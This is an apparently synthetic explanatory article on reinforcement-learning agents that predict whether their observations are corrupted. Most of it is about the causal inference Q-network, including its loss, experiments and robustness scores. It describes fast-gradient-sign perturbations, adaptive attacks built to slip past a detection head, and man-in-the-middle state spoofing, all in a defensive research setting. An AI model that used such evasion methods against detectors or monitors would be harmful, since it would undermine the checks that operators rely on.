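# Agents that predict whether their own observations have been interfered with

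## What it means for an agent to predict that its input is corrupted

Some learning systems estimate, for each input, both how good each available action is and how likely the input is to be corrupted. The corruption may come from electrical noise, a broken sensor or a person who wants the system to fail. The idea appears mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, but there are also versions for image classifiers and agents built on language models.

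The program in reinforcement learning is the agent. At each step it receives an observation (a frame of a video game, say, or the joint angles of a robot), chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. The total reward from one episode, such as one game or one landing, is the return. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and many agents derive theirs from Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. For an action a in a state s of the world,

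Q*(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expected value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out one Q-value per action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

Interference is any change to an observation between the world and the agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from changes to the environment's dynamics, which alter what an action does. Interference doesn't change the true state of the world, so it can affect the rest of an episode only by changing the agent's choice. If a corrupted frame leaves the top-ranked action in place, it doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and detecting it doesn't increase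 that reward, so a system can be excellent at detecting interference and still collect no more reward than before.

An interference label is 1 if something interfered with an observation and 0 if nothing did. A detection head is an extra network output that gives the probability that the label is 1. If it outputs p, its loss is −log p on a corrupted input and −log(1 − p) on a clean one. As with any binary classifier, training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The head can share its early layers with the part of the network that computes Q-values, as in the causal inference Q-network from *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2021).

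### Noise, faults and computed attacks

Noise adds random error to a reading. A faulty sensor may go black, freeze on an old frame, drop some of its values or deliver them late. Neither depends on the weights of the network that reads the result, unlike an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, computed to make a network choose wrongly.

The standard simple attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker takes the loss J that the network, with weights θ, incurs on an input x whose correct answer is y. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in its own direction, in a single step:

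x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Small changes to many inputs can do damage because their effects add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. An agent that reads four game frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so with ε at 0.001 the shift is about 28m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m, the typical shift from random changes is εm√n, or about 0.17m, which is 168 times smaller.

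Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits. Training it on random noise of the same size barely helped, and it still got 86% to 90% of them wrong, depending on the kind of noise. A detector trained on noise may therefore fail to catch attacks. The network's confidence was no use as an alarm either, since it averaged 97.6% on the digits it got wrong.

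Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to game-playing agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. A game has no correct answer to use as y, so they used the agent's own preferred action, first converting the values into probabilities if the agent was a Q-network. They attacked agents for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms, and in many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit storage, so this attacker has to alter the numbers that enter the network, after the camera has captured the image. Other versions of the attack changed a few pixels by a large amount, and one of them added a false ball to Pong, below the real one. Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed other agents trained for the same game, though less, so keeping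 the weights secret gives only partial protection.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the fast gradient sign method is fast but gives a weaker attack than taking several smaller steps while keeping the total change within ε. Catching the single-step version is therefore an easy test for a detector.

The hard test for a detector is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector to mislead both it and the agent. An attacker who has the detection head's gradients can search for an input that changes the agent's action while keeping the head's predicted probability of corruption low. In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) judged the defences then known for machine-learning systems in general to be weak against adaptive opponents. They also distinguished safety from security, noting that an agent with a provably safe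 driving policy can still crash if someone tampers with its sensors.

### Where the training signal comes from

Corrupted observations rarely arrive with labels attached. Designers get their signal from one of four places.

- A simulator's record. The program that injects interference during training notes each time it does so. The labels are exact and cost nothing, but they cover only the kinds of interference that the designer thought to inject.
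- Synthetic attacks. The designer runs an attack such as the fast gradient sign method against the finished network and labels the results as corrupted. Here the gap between training and service may be wider, because a real attacker is free to use another method.
- Clean data only. The designer fits a model of normal observations, or of how one normally follows from another, and scores each new observation by its distance from the model. This needs no guess about the interference. The price is that a genuine but unfamiliar situation also scores high.
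- Surprise in the reward. If the observation promised a good outcome and the reward is poor, something may be wrong with the observation.

A detector that needs only clean data can also monitor the agent's behaviour. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares the agent's current pattern of actions with a reference pattern from training. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell data from one probability distribution apart from data from another. According to the paper, this detector is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks, and it may raise many false alarms in short tasks because it has few actions to compare.

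Reward surprise works only if the agent still receives reward after deployment, through a channel the attacker has not tampered with. Schott and colleagues note that agents ordinarily use reward only in training. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a severe case in which the attacker eavesdrops until they have learned how the system behaves, then feeds the agent false states while steering the real system towards catastrophe. The agent has no model of the system and must recognise the attack from its own trajectory.

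### Error rates and rankings

Most detectors give each observation a score and flag those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The false alarm rate is the share of clean observations that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of corrupted observations that it doesn't. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn corrupted input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC does not depend on how common corruption is, it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how likely a flagged input is to be corrupted.

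*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found that detectors caught some kinds of corruption far better than others. It fitted eight detectors on 30 clean flights by a Q-network that had mastered LunarLander, a game of landing a spacecraft using eight sensor readings. It then altered further flights from step 166 of 500 onwards. Against random noise, and against readings that dropped to zero at random, the best detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. Against observations that arrived several steps late, the best reached 0.697. A late reading looks normal on its own, so a detector that examines one observation at a time can't tell that it is late. At the threshold that caught 95% of the late readings, the best detector also flagged 85% of clean ones.

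The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874 over nine kinds of disturbance, was slow to raise an alarm. It compares each new observation with the one it predicted from the last observation and action. It took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of clean data. Mittag and colleagues added the noise, dropped readings and delays to recordings of finished flights, so the agent never acted on the altered readings. The figures for those cases therefore measure only detection and don't show whether the agent would have landed any better.

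### From a flag to a decision

A flag is useful only if the agent has a fallback, a different way to act when it judges its input corrupted. The agent may switch to a second policy, act on a repaired version of the observation, repeat its last safe action, or hand over to a cautious controller or a human operator. Schott and colleagues describe safety shields, which replace unsafe actions with safe ones. They also mention skipping the suspect observation, which works where observations stream in continuously and not every one requires an action.

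Every fallback has a drawback when the input is actually clean, so the agent needs to know how likely a flag is to be right. That depends heavily on the base rate, the share of observations that are corrupted. Suppose a detector flags 95% of corrupted inputs and 5% of clean ones. At a base rate of 1%, out of 10,000 observations, it flags 95 of the 100 corrupted ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. At a base rate of 20%, 83% of its flags are right.

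It does not follow that the agent should ignore a flag that is usually wrong. Let the fallback gain b when the input is corrupted and cost c when it is clean, both against carrying on as normal. If the probability of corruption is p, the expected gain from the fallback is pb − (1 − p)c, which is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

With b = 10 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a flag means a 16% chance of corruption, that chance is well above the threshold. The last two columns of the table give the total gain over 10,000 observations with those values.

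| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right | Fallback on flags only | Fallback always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | +455 | −8,900 |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | +18,600 | +12,000 |

At the 20% base rate, an agent with no detector does better if it always uses the fallback than if it never does, so a study that tests only at high base rates should compare its system with one that always uses the fallback. When fewer than about one observation in 190 is corrupted, acting on this detector's flags loses more than it gains.

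The rule needs a calibrated probability, and Mittag and colleagues caution that two common detector scores, reconstruction error and disagreement between models, are not calibrated. A trained detection head can also mislead, because its output reflects the base rate of corruption in its training data. If 20% of the training data was corrupted and an output of 83% was accurate there, the same evidence supports only 16% in service when 1% of inputs are corrupted. The corrected figure comes from converting 83% to odds (4.75 to 1) and multiplying by the new prior odds over the old, (1/99) ÷ (20/80), which gives odds of 0.19 to 1. With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 25%, so an agent that trusted the uncorrected 83% would use a fallback that loses on average. The correction assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same in service, which an adaptive attacker will try to prevent. The rule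 also treats each step as separate, but in a real episode b and c depend on where the agent is. For example, repeating the last action for one frame is harmless on a straight road but may not be on a bend.

### Tolerating corruption without detecting it

The main alternative is to train a policy that acts well on corrupted input without predicting whether the input is corrupted. Schott and colleagues call adversarial training the most used defence against adversarial attacks in reinforcement learning. During this training, an attacker looks for the perturbation that lowers the agent's expected reward the most, and the agent looks for the policy that keeps expected reward as high as possible in that worst case. In the original image experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on its own adversarial digits, and its error on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

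*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes two refinements for agents. The first makes the policy consistent, so that a small change in the observation barely changes its choice of action. Earlier work proved that this consistency bounds how much an attacker can reduce performance. The second trains the attacker as another learning agent and trains the policy against it.

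Training an agent to tolerate corrupted observations also has drawbacks. Schott and colleagues warn that designing for protection against too wide a range of perturbations can produce a policy that gives every action the same probability in every situation. Wu and colleagues find that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often fails against attacks not included in the training. They do not consider detection safer, because it may miss sufficiently stealthy attacks.

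Whether an agent needs to predict corruption explicitly depends largely on how much information the corrupted input retains. A slightly perturbed input still contains enough information to choose the right action, so a robust policy can do so without flagging the corruption. A blacked-out frame contains no useful information, so the agent has to rely on memory or outside help. A policy with memory might learn to act through the blackout without ever outputting a probability of corruption. An explicit probability is more useful when the fallback is outside the policy, such as a human operator, or when the relative harm of false alarms and missed corruption changes after training, because an operator can then adjust the threshold without retraining the agent.

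## A Q-network with an interference head: design and training

The causal inference Q-network, or CIQ, learns to act on corrupted observations and to predict which observations are corrupted. Yang and colleagues first presented it in a 2021 workshop paper, *Causal Inference Q-Network*, and then at the AAAI conference in 2022. The network has one encoder, one detection head and two sets of layers that compute Q-values, one for clean observations and one for corrupted ones. The detection head's output determines which set the agent uses at each step.

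### The observation model

At each step the environment produces a true observation x. A noise generator draws the interference label i, which is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent receives

x′ = i · I(x) + (1 − i) · x

where I is the function that does the corrupting. If i is 0 the agent sees x unchanged, and if i is 1 it sees only I(x). Yang and colleagues use four versions of I.

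- Gaussian noise adds a random number with mean zero to each value in the observation.
- An adversarial perturbation comes from the fast gradient sign method.
- A black-out sets every value to zero.
- A frozen frame replaces the current observation with the one from the step before.

If the generator freezes the observation for several steps in a row, the agent keeps seeing the last observation from before the freeze. The released training script for one of the test environments, *1-banana-navigator-main.py*, does this by keeping a copy of the previous observation and not updating it while the interference lasts.

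A frozen frame is accurate but one or more steps old, which may not matter much in a slow game. During a black-out, the agent can use only its earlier observations.

The usefulness of those earlier observations depends on the model's assumption that the generator draws i at each step independently of the state and of earlier draws. If the interference rate is 20% and the agent remembers four steps, all four are corrupted with probability 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, so the agent nearly always has a recent clean observation. Ten black frames in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 10 million. However, a camera that overheats goes black and stays black, and an attacker would wait for the moments when a wrong action does the most harm. CIQ therefore trains on short, scattered interruptions, which may not prepare an agent for a long one.

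### One observation through the network

The encoder f, a stack of neural-network layers, turns the received observation into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. The detection head g turns the latent state into a probability of interference:

z = f(x′)
p = g(z)

When the agent is in service, it then draws a predicted label î, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It joins the latent state and this label to those of the last few steps. The resulting history, h, goes to the two sets of Q-value layers, which this account calls Q₀ for clean input and Q₁ for corrupted input. The label selects between them:

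Q(h, a) = î · Q₁(h, a) + (1 − î) · Q₀(h, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest value. If a game screen goes black, the encoder produces a latent state unlike any ordinary screen's, the head outputs a p near 1, and î is almost certainly 1. Q₁ then estimates the action values from a history whose last entry is empty but whose earlier entries show, for example, where the ball was and which way it was moving. Q₁ uses the labels in the history to distinguish the reliable earlier entries from the unreliable ones.

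A frozen frame is harder for the head to detect, because the head comes before the history in this sequence and uses only the current latent state. A frozen frame was a true observation one step earlier, so nothing in it looks wrong. If the head can't tell frozen frames from fresh ones at all, it minimises its loss by outputting the base rate, and at a base rate of 20% the agent would switch to Q₁ on a random fifth of its steps. The freeze can be detected only by comparing neighbouring latent states, which are identical. Q₀ and Q₁ both receive the history, so they can make that comparison without the label.

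Drawing the label at random also has a price when the head is unsure. Suppose p is 0.3 and the agent has two actions, with these values:

| | Value if clean (Q₀) | Value if corrupted (Q₁) | Average at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Action B | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |

Action A is better on average, and an agent that weighted the two sets of values by their probabilities would always take it, for an expected value of 7.0. An agent that draws a label takes B 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 4.3, or about 6.2. Under the earlier rule for fallbacks, b is 5 and c is 6, so switching to B is better only when p is above 6/11, about 55%, but an agent that draws a label can take B even when p is lower. The loss in expected value disappears as p approaches 0 or 1, so it matters little for black-outs and more for corruption that is hard for the head to recognise.

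### Training and the loss

Training follows ordinary Q-learning, except that the agent also stores an interference label for each step. The agent receives the observation x′, takes an action and gets a reward. It stores these, along with the next observation and the label, in a replay memory, a large store of past steps from which it later draws random batches for training.

In training the true label i selects the set of Q-values instead of a drawn î. A batch entry with i = 1 trains the encoder and Q₁, and one with i = 0 trains the encoder and Q₀. The Q-learning part of the loss is the squared difference between the network's current estimate and a target:

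L_Q = (r + γ · max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a))²

Here r is the reward, h′ is the history at the next step, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. A slowly updated copy of the network usually supplies the target, so that the target doesn't shift with every training step.

The second part of the loss trains the detection head. As Yang and colleagues print it, the whole loss is

L = L_Q + λ · [i · log p + (1 − i) · log(1 − p)]

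where λ sets how much the head's accuracy counts. Training is supposed to make L small, but the expression in square brackets is a log-likelihood, which is large when the head is right. Take a corrupted observation, with i = 1. If the head correctly outputs p = 0.9, the bracket is −0.11. If it wrongly outputs 0.1, the bracket is −2.30, which makes the loss lower. An optimiser that followed the printed formula would push p towards 0 on corrupted observations and towards 1 on clean ones, and the loss would fall without limit. The bracket needs a minus sign in front of it:

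L = L_Q − λ · [i · log p + (1 − i) · log(1 − p)]

That restores cross-entropy, the usual loss for a detection head. The plus sign is most likely a mistake in the write-up, since a loss without a minimum would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The released script doesn't show which sign was used, because it imports the agent and its learning step from another file.

A likely source of the slip is a related model from causal inference, the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). The documentation for *Causal Effect VAE*, an implementation in the Pyro probabilistic programming library, gives an objective that adds the log-likelihood of the label to other terms. The plus sign is correct there because training maximises the objective.

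Because training uses the true label, the switch doesn't depend on p, so the reward can't reach the head through it and the head learns only from the labels. Mistakes of the same size therefore count equally in the head's training, whether they occur when any action would do or just before a crash. The encoder receives both signals, so the latent state has to serve both the Q-values and the detector.

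The other consequence is a mismatch between training and deployment. Q₁ trains only on histories whose latest observation is corrupted, so if the head raises a false alarm in deployment, Q₁ receives a kind of history it was never trained on. If the head misses a corruption, Q₀ has the same problem with, for example, a black frame. Training with the head's own predictions would expose Q₀ and Q₁ to some of these mistakes, but early in training, when the head is inaccurate, it would also give each many examples meant for the other.

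### What CIQ takes from treatment-effect networks

The switch between two sets of output layers comes from networks that estimate the effect of a treatment. In a medical study, each patient either gets a drug or doesn't, so nobody observes what would have happened to that patient otherwise. The treated and untreated groups may also differ from the start, for instance because doctors give the drug to sicker patients. Comparing the two groups would then make the drug look worse than it is.

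TARNet, the treatment-agnostic representation network that Shalit and colleagues published in 2017, passes every patient's data through shared layers and then through one of two output branches. One branch predicts the outcome with treatment, and the other predicts the outcome without it. Each patient's data is used to train only the branch that matches whether they were treated. After training, the network can run a new patient's data through both branches, and the difference between the outputs is the estimated effect of the treatment.

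CIQ puts the interference label in the place of the treatment.

| | Treatment-effect network | CIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Patient's data | Received observation |
| Binary variable | Treated or not | Corrupted or not |
| Output of each branch | Health outcome | Q-value of each action |
| Who sets the binary variable | Often a doctor who knows the patient | A random draw |
| Use of the two branches | Subtract one output from the other | Pick one |

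CEVAE adds a hidden variable z to this design. In the version in CausalML, a Python library for causal inference, z is a confounder, meaning that it affects both which patients get the treatment and what the outcome is. The model has to infer z from the observed data. It also has separate networks for treated and untreated cases, which according to Pyro lets it handle data where one group is much larger than the other. CIQ needs this too, because at a 10% interference rate Q₀ gets nine times as many examples as Q₁. Pyro's version also predicts the treatment from the input, much as CIQ's head predicts the label. Two of the four network options in the script for the banana environment still carry the name CEVAE, which reflects CIQ's descent from this model.

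Medicine needs this machinery because doctors choose treatments with the patient in view, which confounds treatment and outcome. That problem is mostly absent from CIQ, whose generator draws the label without using the state. As in a randomised trial, the two groups are alike on average, so there is no confounding to remove. The agent also never computes the effect of interference, Q₁ − Q₀. It uses the two branches only to find a good action for its current observation.

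Shalit and colleagues also described a second version of their network, which penalises differences between the latent states of treated and untreated patients to make the two groups comparable. If it met this aim perfectly, the latent state would carry no trace of the treatment. CIQ's label loss instead trains the encoder to keep that trace, because the detection head depends on it. The second version also gives more weight to patients from the rarer group. If 20% of patients get the drug, each of them counts 2.5 times and each of the others 0.625 times, so both groups have the same total influence. CIQ's loss gives every example the same weight, even though its rarer branch learns from fewer of them.

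One can derive the same architecture without any causal assumption. If the input is corrupted with probability p, the expected value of an action is

p · Q₁(h, a) + (1 − p) · Q₀(h, a)

This is the law of total expectation, by which the average over all cases equals the sum of the averages within each case, each weighted by how often that case occurs. Using it already requires an estimate of p and two value functions, which CIQ has. The later description of the method also puts somewhat less emphasis on causality. The workshop paper's abstract stressed "the importance of the causal relation", while the AAAI abstract presents a deep Q-network with an auxiliary task and calls the method "inspired by causal inference".

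The released script does introduce real confounding, though in a different way. In the published algorithm, the agent acts on the observation it receives, corrupted or not. In the script, the agent chooses its action from the clean observation, and the script then corrupts the copy that goes into the replay memory. The stored records therefore pair a corrupted observation with an action the agent chose with full knowledge of the state.

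Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common states. A risky action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −1 in the second, and a safe action gives 0.6 in both. An agent that sees the state takes the risky action in the first state and the safe one in the second. If the script then blacks out some of the stored observations, the records under "black screen" contain a reward of 1 for the risky action and 0.6 for the safe one. A network that learns from them will take the risky action whenever the screen goes black, although its true average reward there is 0. This error arises because the hidden state influenced both the choice of action and the reward. Enough random exploration would correct the records, but the script cuts it to 1% of actions after about 2,300 steps.

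CIQ's switch does not reduce this bias, because Q₁ learns from the same records. The history would reduce it by letting the network infer the state from earlier steps. A comment in the script calls it demo code, so the script may not reflect how Yang and colleagues trained the agents in their published experiments. During evaluation, the script corrupts observations before the agent acts, so the agent does not act on corrupted input until it is tested.

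### How labels can reduce the samples needed

Yang and colleagues use a small bandit problem to show why a label might help an agent learn. Each step is independent, so actions don't affect later states. There are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The agent can decline to play, which gives no reward, or place a bet whose chance of winning depends on the state. To choose well, it has to learn the chance of winning in each state by betting and seeing what happens.

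Now a black-out occurs 20% of the time in state 1, making the agent read 0 instead of 1, and never occurs in state 0. The agent is in state 1 on half of all steps. Without labels, it can learn about state 1 only from steps on which it reads 1, which make up 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the total. It therefore needs n/0.4 = 2.5n steps to collect n useful samples. With labels, it knows that a flagged 0 was really a 1, so it can use every step in state 1 and needs n/0.5 = 2n steps. For 100 samples, that means 200 steps instead of 250, or 20% fewer. In general, the percentage reduction equals the black-out rate in state 1.

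The agent needs fewer steps with labels in the bandit because only state 1 suffers black-outs, so the label reveals the state. CIQ's own observation model lacks this feature, since its labels are independent of the state. If black-outs occurred 20% of the time in both states, a flagged 0 could come from either and wouldn't help the agent learn about state 1 in particular. The agent would then need 2.5n steps with or without labels.

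Labels would still help by keeping corrupted samples out of the estimates for clean ones. Under black-outs in both states, 60% of readings are 0, and a sixth of these come from state 1. Suppose a bet wins or loses one unit, with a 45% chance of winning in state 0 and a 90% chance in state 1. An agent without labels sees a win rate of 52.5% on readings of 0, so it always bets and gains an average of 0.35 per step. An agent with labels can decline to bet on unflagged zeros, where betting loses 0.1 on average. It can still bet on flagged zeros, where the two states are equally likely and betting gains 0.35 on average. Overall, it gains an average of 0.39 per step.

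The agent needs the label when it acts to get that gain, but once deployed it has only the detection head. In the bandit, a blacked-out 1 looks identical to a real 0, so no head could tell them apart. If a game's screen is never entirely black in normal play, a head could detect blackouts almost perfectly. The benefit from labels therefore depends on how recognisable the corruption is, as well as how common it is. The bandit example doesn't show how large the benefit would be in a video game. Measuring that requires experiments that compare CIQ with agents trained without labels.

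### Who supplies the labels

CIQ takes its labels from a simulator's record. In the banana script, one function corrupts the observation and returns the result with its label, and the script stores both in the replay memory. A setting called "causal" can replace the stored labels with 0 at every step, so a designer can train on the same kinds of corruption with and without label information.

Labels are harder to get outside a simulator, because a robot's log records sensor readings but not which of them were wrong. The designer can add labels by corrupting good recordings, as the noise generator does. But these recordings are of limited use for training a policy because, as in the demo script, the recorded actions came from a controller that saw the good readings. To avoid this flaw, the designer has to corrupt the readings while the robot is running and let it act on them, which means accepting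 that a real machine will make some mistakes.

Simple rules could label two of the four interferences. A blacked-out observation is all zeros, and a frozen one is identical to the observation before it, although the second rule gives false alarms in a simulator whenever nothing on the screen moves. For these two faults, a trained detection head adds little to the rules, and any advantage of CIQ would have to come from Q₁ and the history. Noise and adversarial perturbations follow no such simple pattern, so accurate labels for them have to come from the program that added the interference.

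## A Q-network with an interference head: what the experiments show

Yang and colleagues tested CIQ on four small tasks. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent reads four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and earns one point per step, up to 200. Pixel Cartpole is the same game with a 400-by-600-pixel image as the observation. In Banana Collector, the agent moves around a three-dimensional arena, reads 37 numbers and earns a point for each correct banana it picks up. The last task is LunarLander, the spacecraft game in which Mittag and colleagues compared detectors.

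Yang and colleagues tested interference rates from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points and trained each agent 50 times. Training stopped when the agent reached a target return (195 in Cartpole, 12 in Banana Collector, 200 in LunarLander) or after 400 episodes. Agents that reached the target therefore had little chance to exceed it, and those that fell short might have reached it with more training. The final returns mainly show which agents can learn a task within 400 episodes.

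### The baselines

Every agent had 9.7 million parameters, so CIQ's second set of Q-value layers gave it no advantage in size. The simplest baseline was an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) trained on corrupted observations without labels. When the interference is adversarial, this amounts to a basic form of adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also tried common improvements such as double DQN, which corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values, and found no significant benefit against interference.

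DQN-CF gets the same labels as CIQ. During training, it receives the true label as an extra input alongside the observations. A separate classifier learns to predict the label, and after training its prediction replaces the true label. This makes DQN-CF the most informative comparison. If its classifier is as accurate as CIQ's head and its return is still lower, better detection can't explain CIQ's lead.

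DQN-SA has the simplest fallback. When its classifier flags an observation, it repeats the action it chose for the last unflagged one, a common engineering practice when a controller misses a reading. With independent interference at a 20% rate, a run of corrupted observations lasts 1.25 steps on average, so the agent seldom repeats an action for long. At a 50% rate, the average is 2 steps.

The other two baselines, DVRLQ and DVRLQ-CF, adapt a general method for tasks in which the agent can't observe the full state. The method learns to estimate the hidden state from past observations, and DVRLQ-CF adds an interference classifier.

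Yang and colleagues report that CIQ clearly outperformed all five baselines under every type of interference. Plain DQN could not handle a 20% interference rate. At the same rate, DQN-CF and DQN-SA were competitive in some tasks and did badly in others. The DVRLQ agents missed the target in most experiments. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because a general method is inefficient on a problem with a specific structure. The 400-episode limit may also have hurt these agents, which have to learn a model of the hidden state as well as a policy.

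### How accurately the head detects interference

*Causal Inference Q-Network* reports the accuracy of the predicted labels in Cartpole at a 20% interference rate. A detector that labeled every observation "clean" would be 80% accurate at that rate.

Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms into one figure, but it still limits how high each rate can be. Corrupted observations make up a fifth of the total and clean ones four-fifths, so the miss rate is at most the overall error rate divided by 0.2, and the false alarm rate is at most the overall error rate divided by 0.8.

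| Interference | Accuracy | Highest possible miss rate | Highest possible false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 98.2% | 9% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 95.7% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Black-out | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen frame | 90.8% | 46% | 11.5% |

For frozen frames, the head may therefore miss almost half of the corrupted observations, or it may catch all of them but raise a false alarm on about one in nine clean observations. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

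The frozen-frame figure is also surprising because a head that uses only the current observation, as in the equations for CIQ, could hardly do better than 80% on frozen frames. The tested head probably received several observations at once, and Yang and colleagues do describe the network in one place as mapping the whole stack of recent observations to the latent state. Even so, the head does worse than simply flagging repeated observations, which would make no errors in Cartpole because the readings change at every step.

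The other three kinds of interference are fairly easy to detect in this task, and black-outs are the easiest. The Gaussian noise has the same variance as the recorded states, so it is about as large as the readings' normal variation. With four readings, the fast gradient sign method can produce only 16 combinations of directions for the head to learn. An image allows vastly more, so the 95.7% may not carry over to camera input.

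### Whether detection explains the higher return

In Cartpole with 20% Gaussian noise, DQN-CF detects interference as well as CIQ does, but its average return is 147.7 against CIQ's 195.1. At 98.2% accuracy, an agent mislabels between three and four steps in 200. Both agents make about the same number of labelling errors, so those errors don't explain the 47-point gap in return.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Cartpole returns lie between 0 and 200, which limits how much the runs can vary. If each figure averages 50 runs, the gap is therefore at least 3.6 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages.

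*Causal Inference Q-Network* also tests versions of CIQ with one component missing.

| Agent | Average return in Cartpole |
|---|---|
| Full CIQ | 195.1 |
| CIQ without the label as an input to the Q-value layers | 152.1 |
| CIQ without the second Q-network | 150.1 |
| DQN-CF | 147.7 |
| CIQ without true labels in training | 135.1 |

The differences between the three middle rows are too small to interpret. The appendix's comparison across the four tasks gives a second Cartpole result for DQN-CF, 140.5, which differs from the first by 7 points.

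CIQ without its second Q-network has much the same design as DQN-CF, with a single set of Q-value layers that receives a label as input, and it earns about the same return. The remaining difference is that DQN-CF receives only the label for the current step, while CIQ also receives the labels for the earlier steps in its history. If the agent looks at four observations and the corruption rate is 20%, at least one of the three earlier observations is corrupted 49% of the time, and DQN-CF receives no label for it. But the history of labels doesn't help much on its own, since CIQ with a single Q-network has that history and earns only 150.1. The second Q-network doesn't help much on its own either, and the agent earns the full return only when it has both.

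In principle, a single network with the label as an input could learn everything that two switched networks can. But it would have to learn to use the label as a switch, whereas CIQ has the switch built in. CIQ's advantage may therefore be that it learns faster, and training for more than 400 episodes might have narrowed the gap.

Removing the true labels hurts performance most, but this doesn't isolate the value of detecting interference while the agent is acting, because the two Q-networks also can't specialise without the labels. A more direct test would replace the head's output in a fully trained CIQ with the true label, a constant "clean" label or a random label. If the return hardly changed, the benefit of the labels would have come during training. A collapse under the constant label would mean that the agent depends on detection while acting.

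The paper also gives a correlation of 0.11 between label accuracy and return. Taken at face value, differences in accuracy would account for about 1% of the variation in return. But the accuracies cluster near the top of the scale and many of the returns cluster at the target where training stopped, so neither varied much. A head with 60% accuracy might well produce a much worse agent. The correlation is therefore weak evidence either way about whether detection matters.

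In Banana Collector, CIQ and DQN-CF tie at 12.5. Both scores are just above the target of 12, so the tie may mean only that both agents reached the point where training stopped, and one could have learned faster or gone on to a higher return. The tie may also be real. Agents may gain less from careful handling of corrupted input in Banana Collector, because a wrong turn wastes a little time, while a few wrong pushes can drop the pole and end the episode. Either way, a separate classifier and an ordinary Q-network were enough to reach the target in this task.

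### Two measures of robustness

Yang and colleagues introduced a score called CLEVER-Q to measure how large a change in the input has to be before it can change the agent's action. In a given state s, let a* be the action with the highest Q-value. For every other action a, the score compares the lead of a* with the fastest rate, Lₐ, at which a change in the input can reduce that lead:

β = min over a of [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)] / Lₐ

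If a* leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the action. The score is the average of β over many clean states. Lₐ is hard to compute, so the method estimates it with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for inferring the largest possible value from a sample.

The action correction rate, or AC-Rate, is the share of steps on which the agent takes the same action on the corrupted input as it would on the clean one. Yang and colleagues computed AC-Rates and CLEVER-Q scores in Cartpole. They measured the size of a change differently for each type of interference, so the CLEVER-Q scores are comparable only within a type.

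| Interference and rate | AC-Rate, DQN | AC-Rate, CIQ | CLEVER-Q, DQN | CLEVER-Q, CIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 10% | 82.1% | 99.6% | 0.176 | 0.221 |
| Gaussian, 20% | 72.2% | 98.5% | 0.130 | 0.235 |
| Gaussian, 30% | 69.7% | 98.1% | 0.109 | 0.232 |
| Adversarial, 10% | 62.2% | 99.5% | 0.169 | 0.248 |
| Adversarial, 20% | 9.7% | 98.5% | 0.171 | 0.236 |
| Adversarial, 30% | 1.2% | 98.1% | 0.052 | 0.230 |

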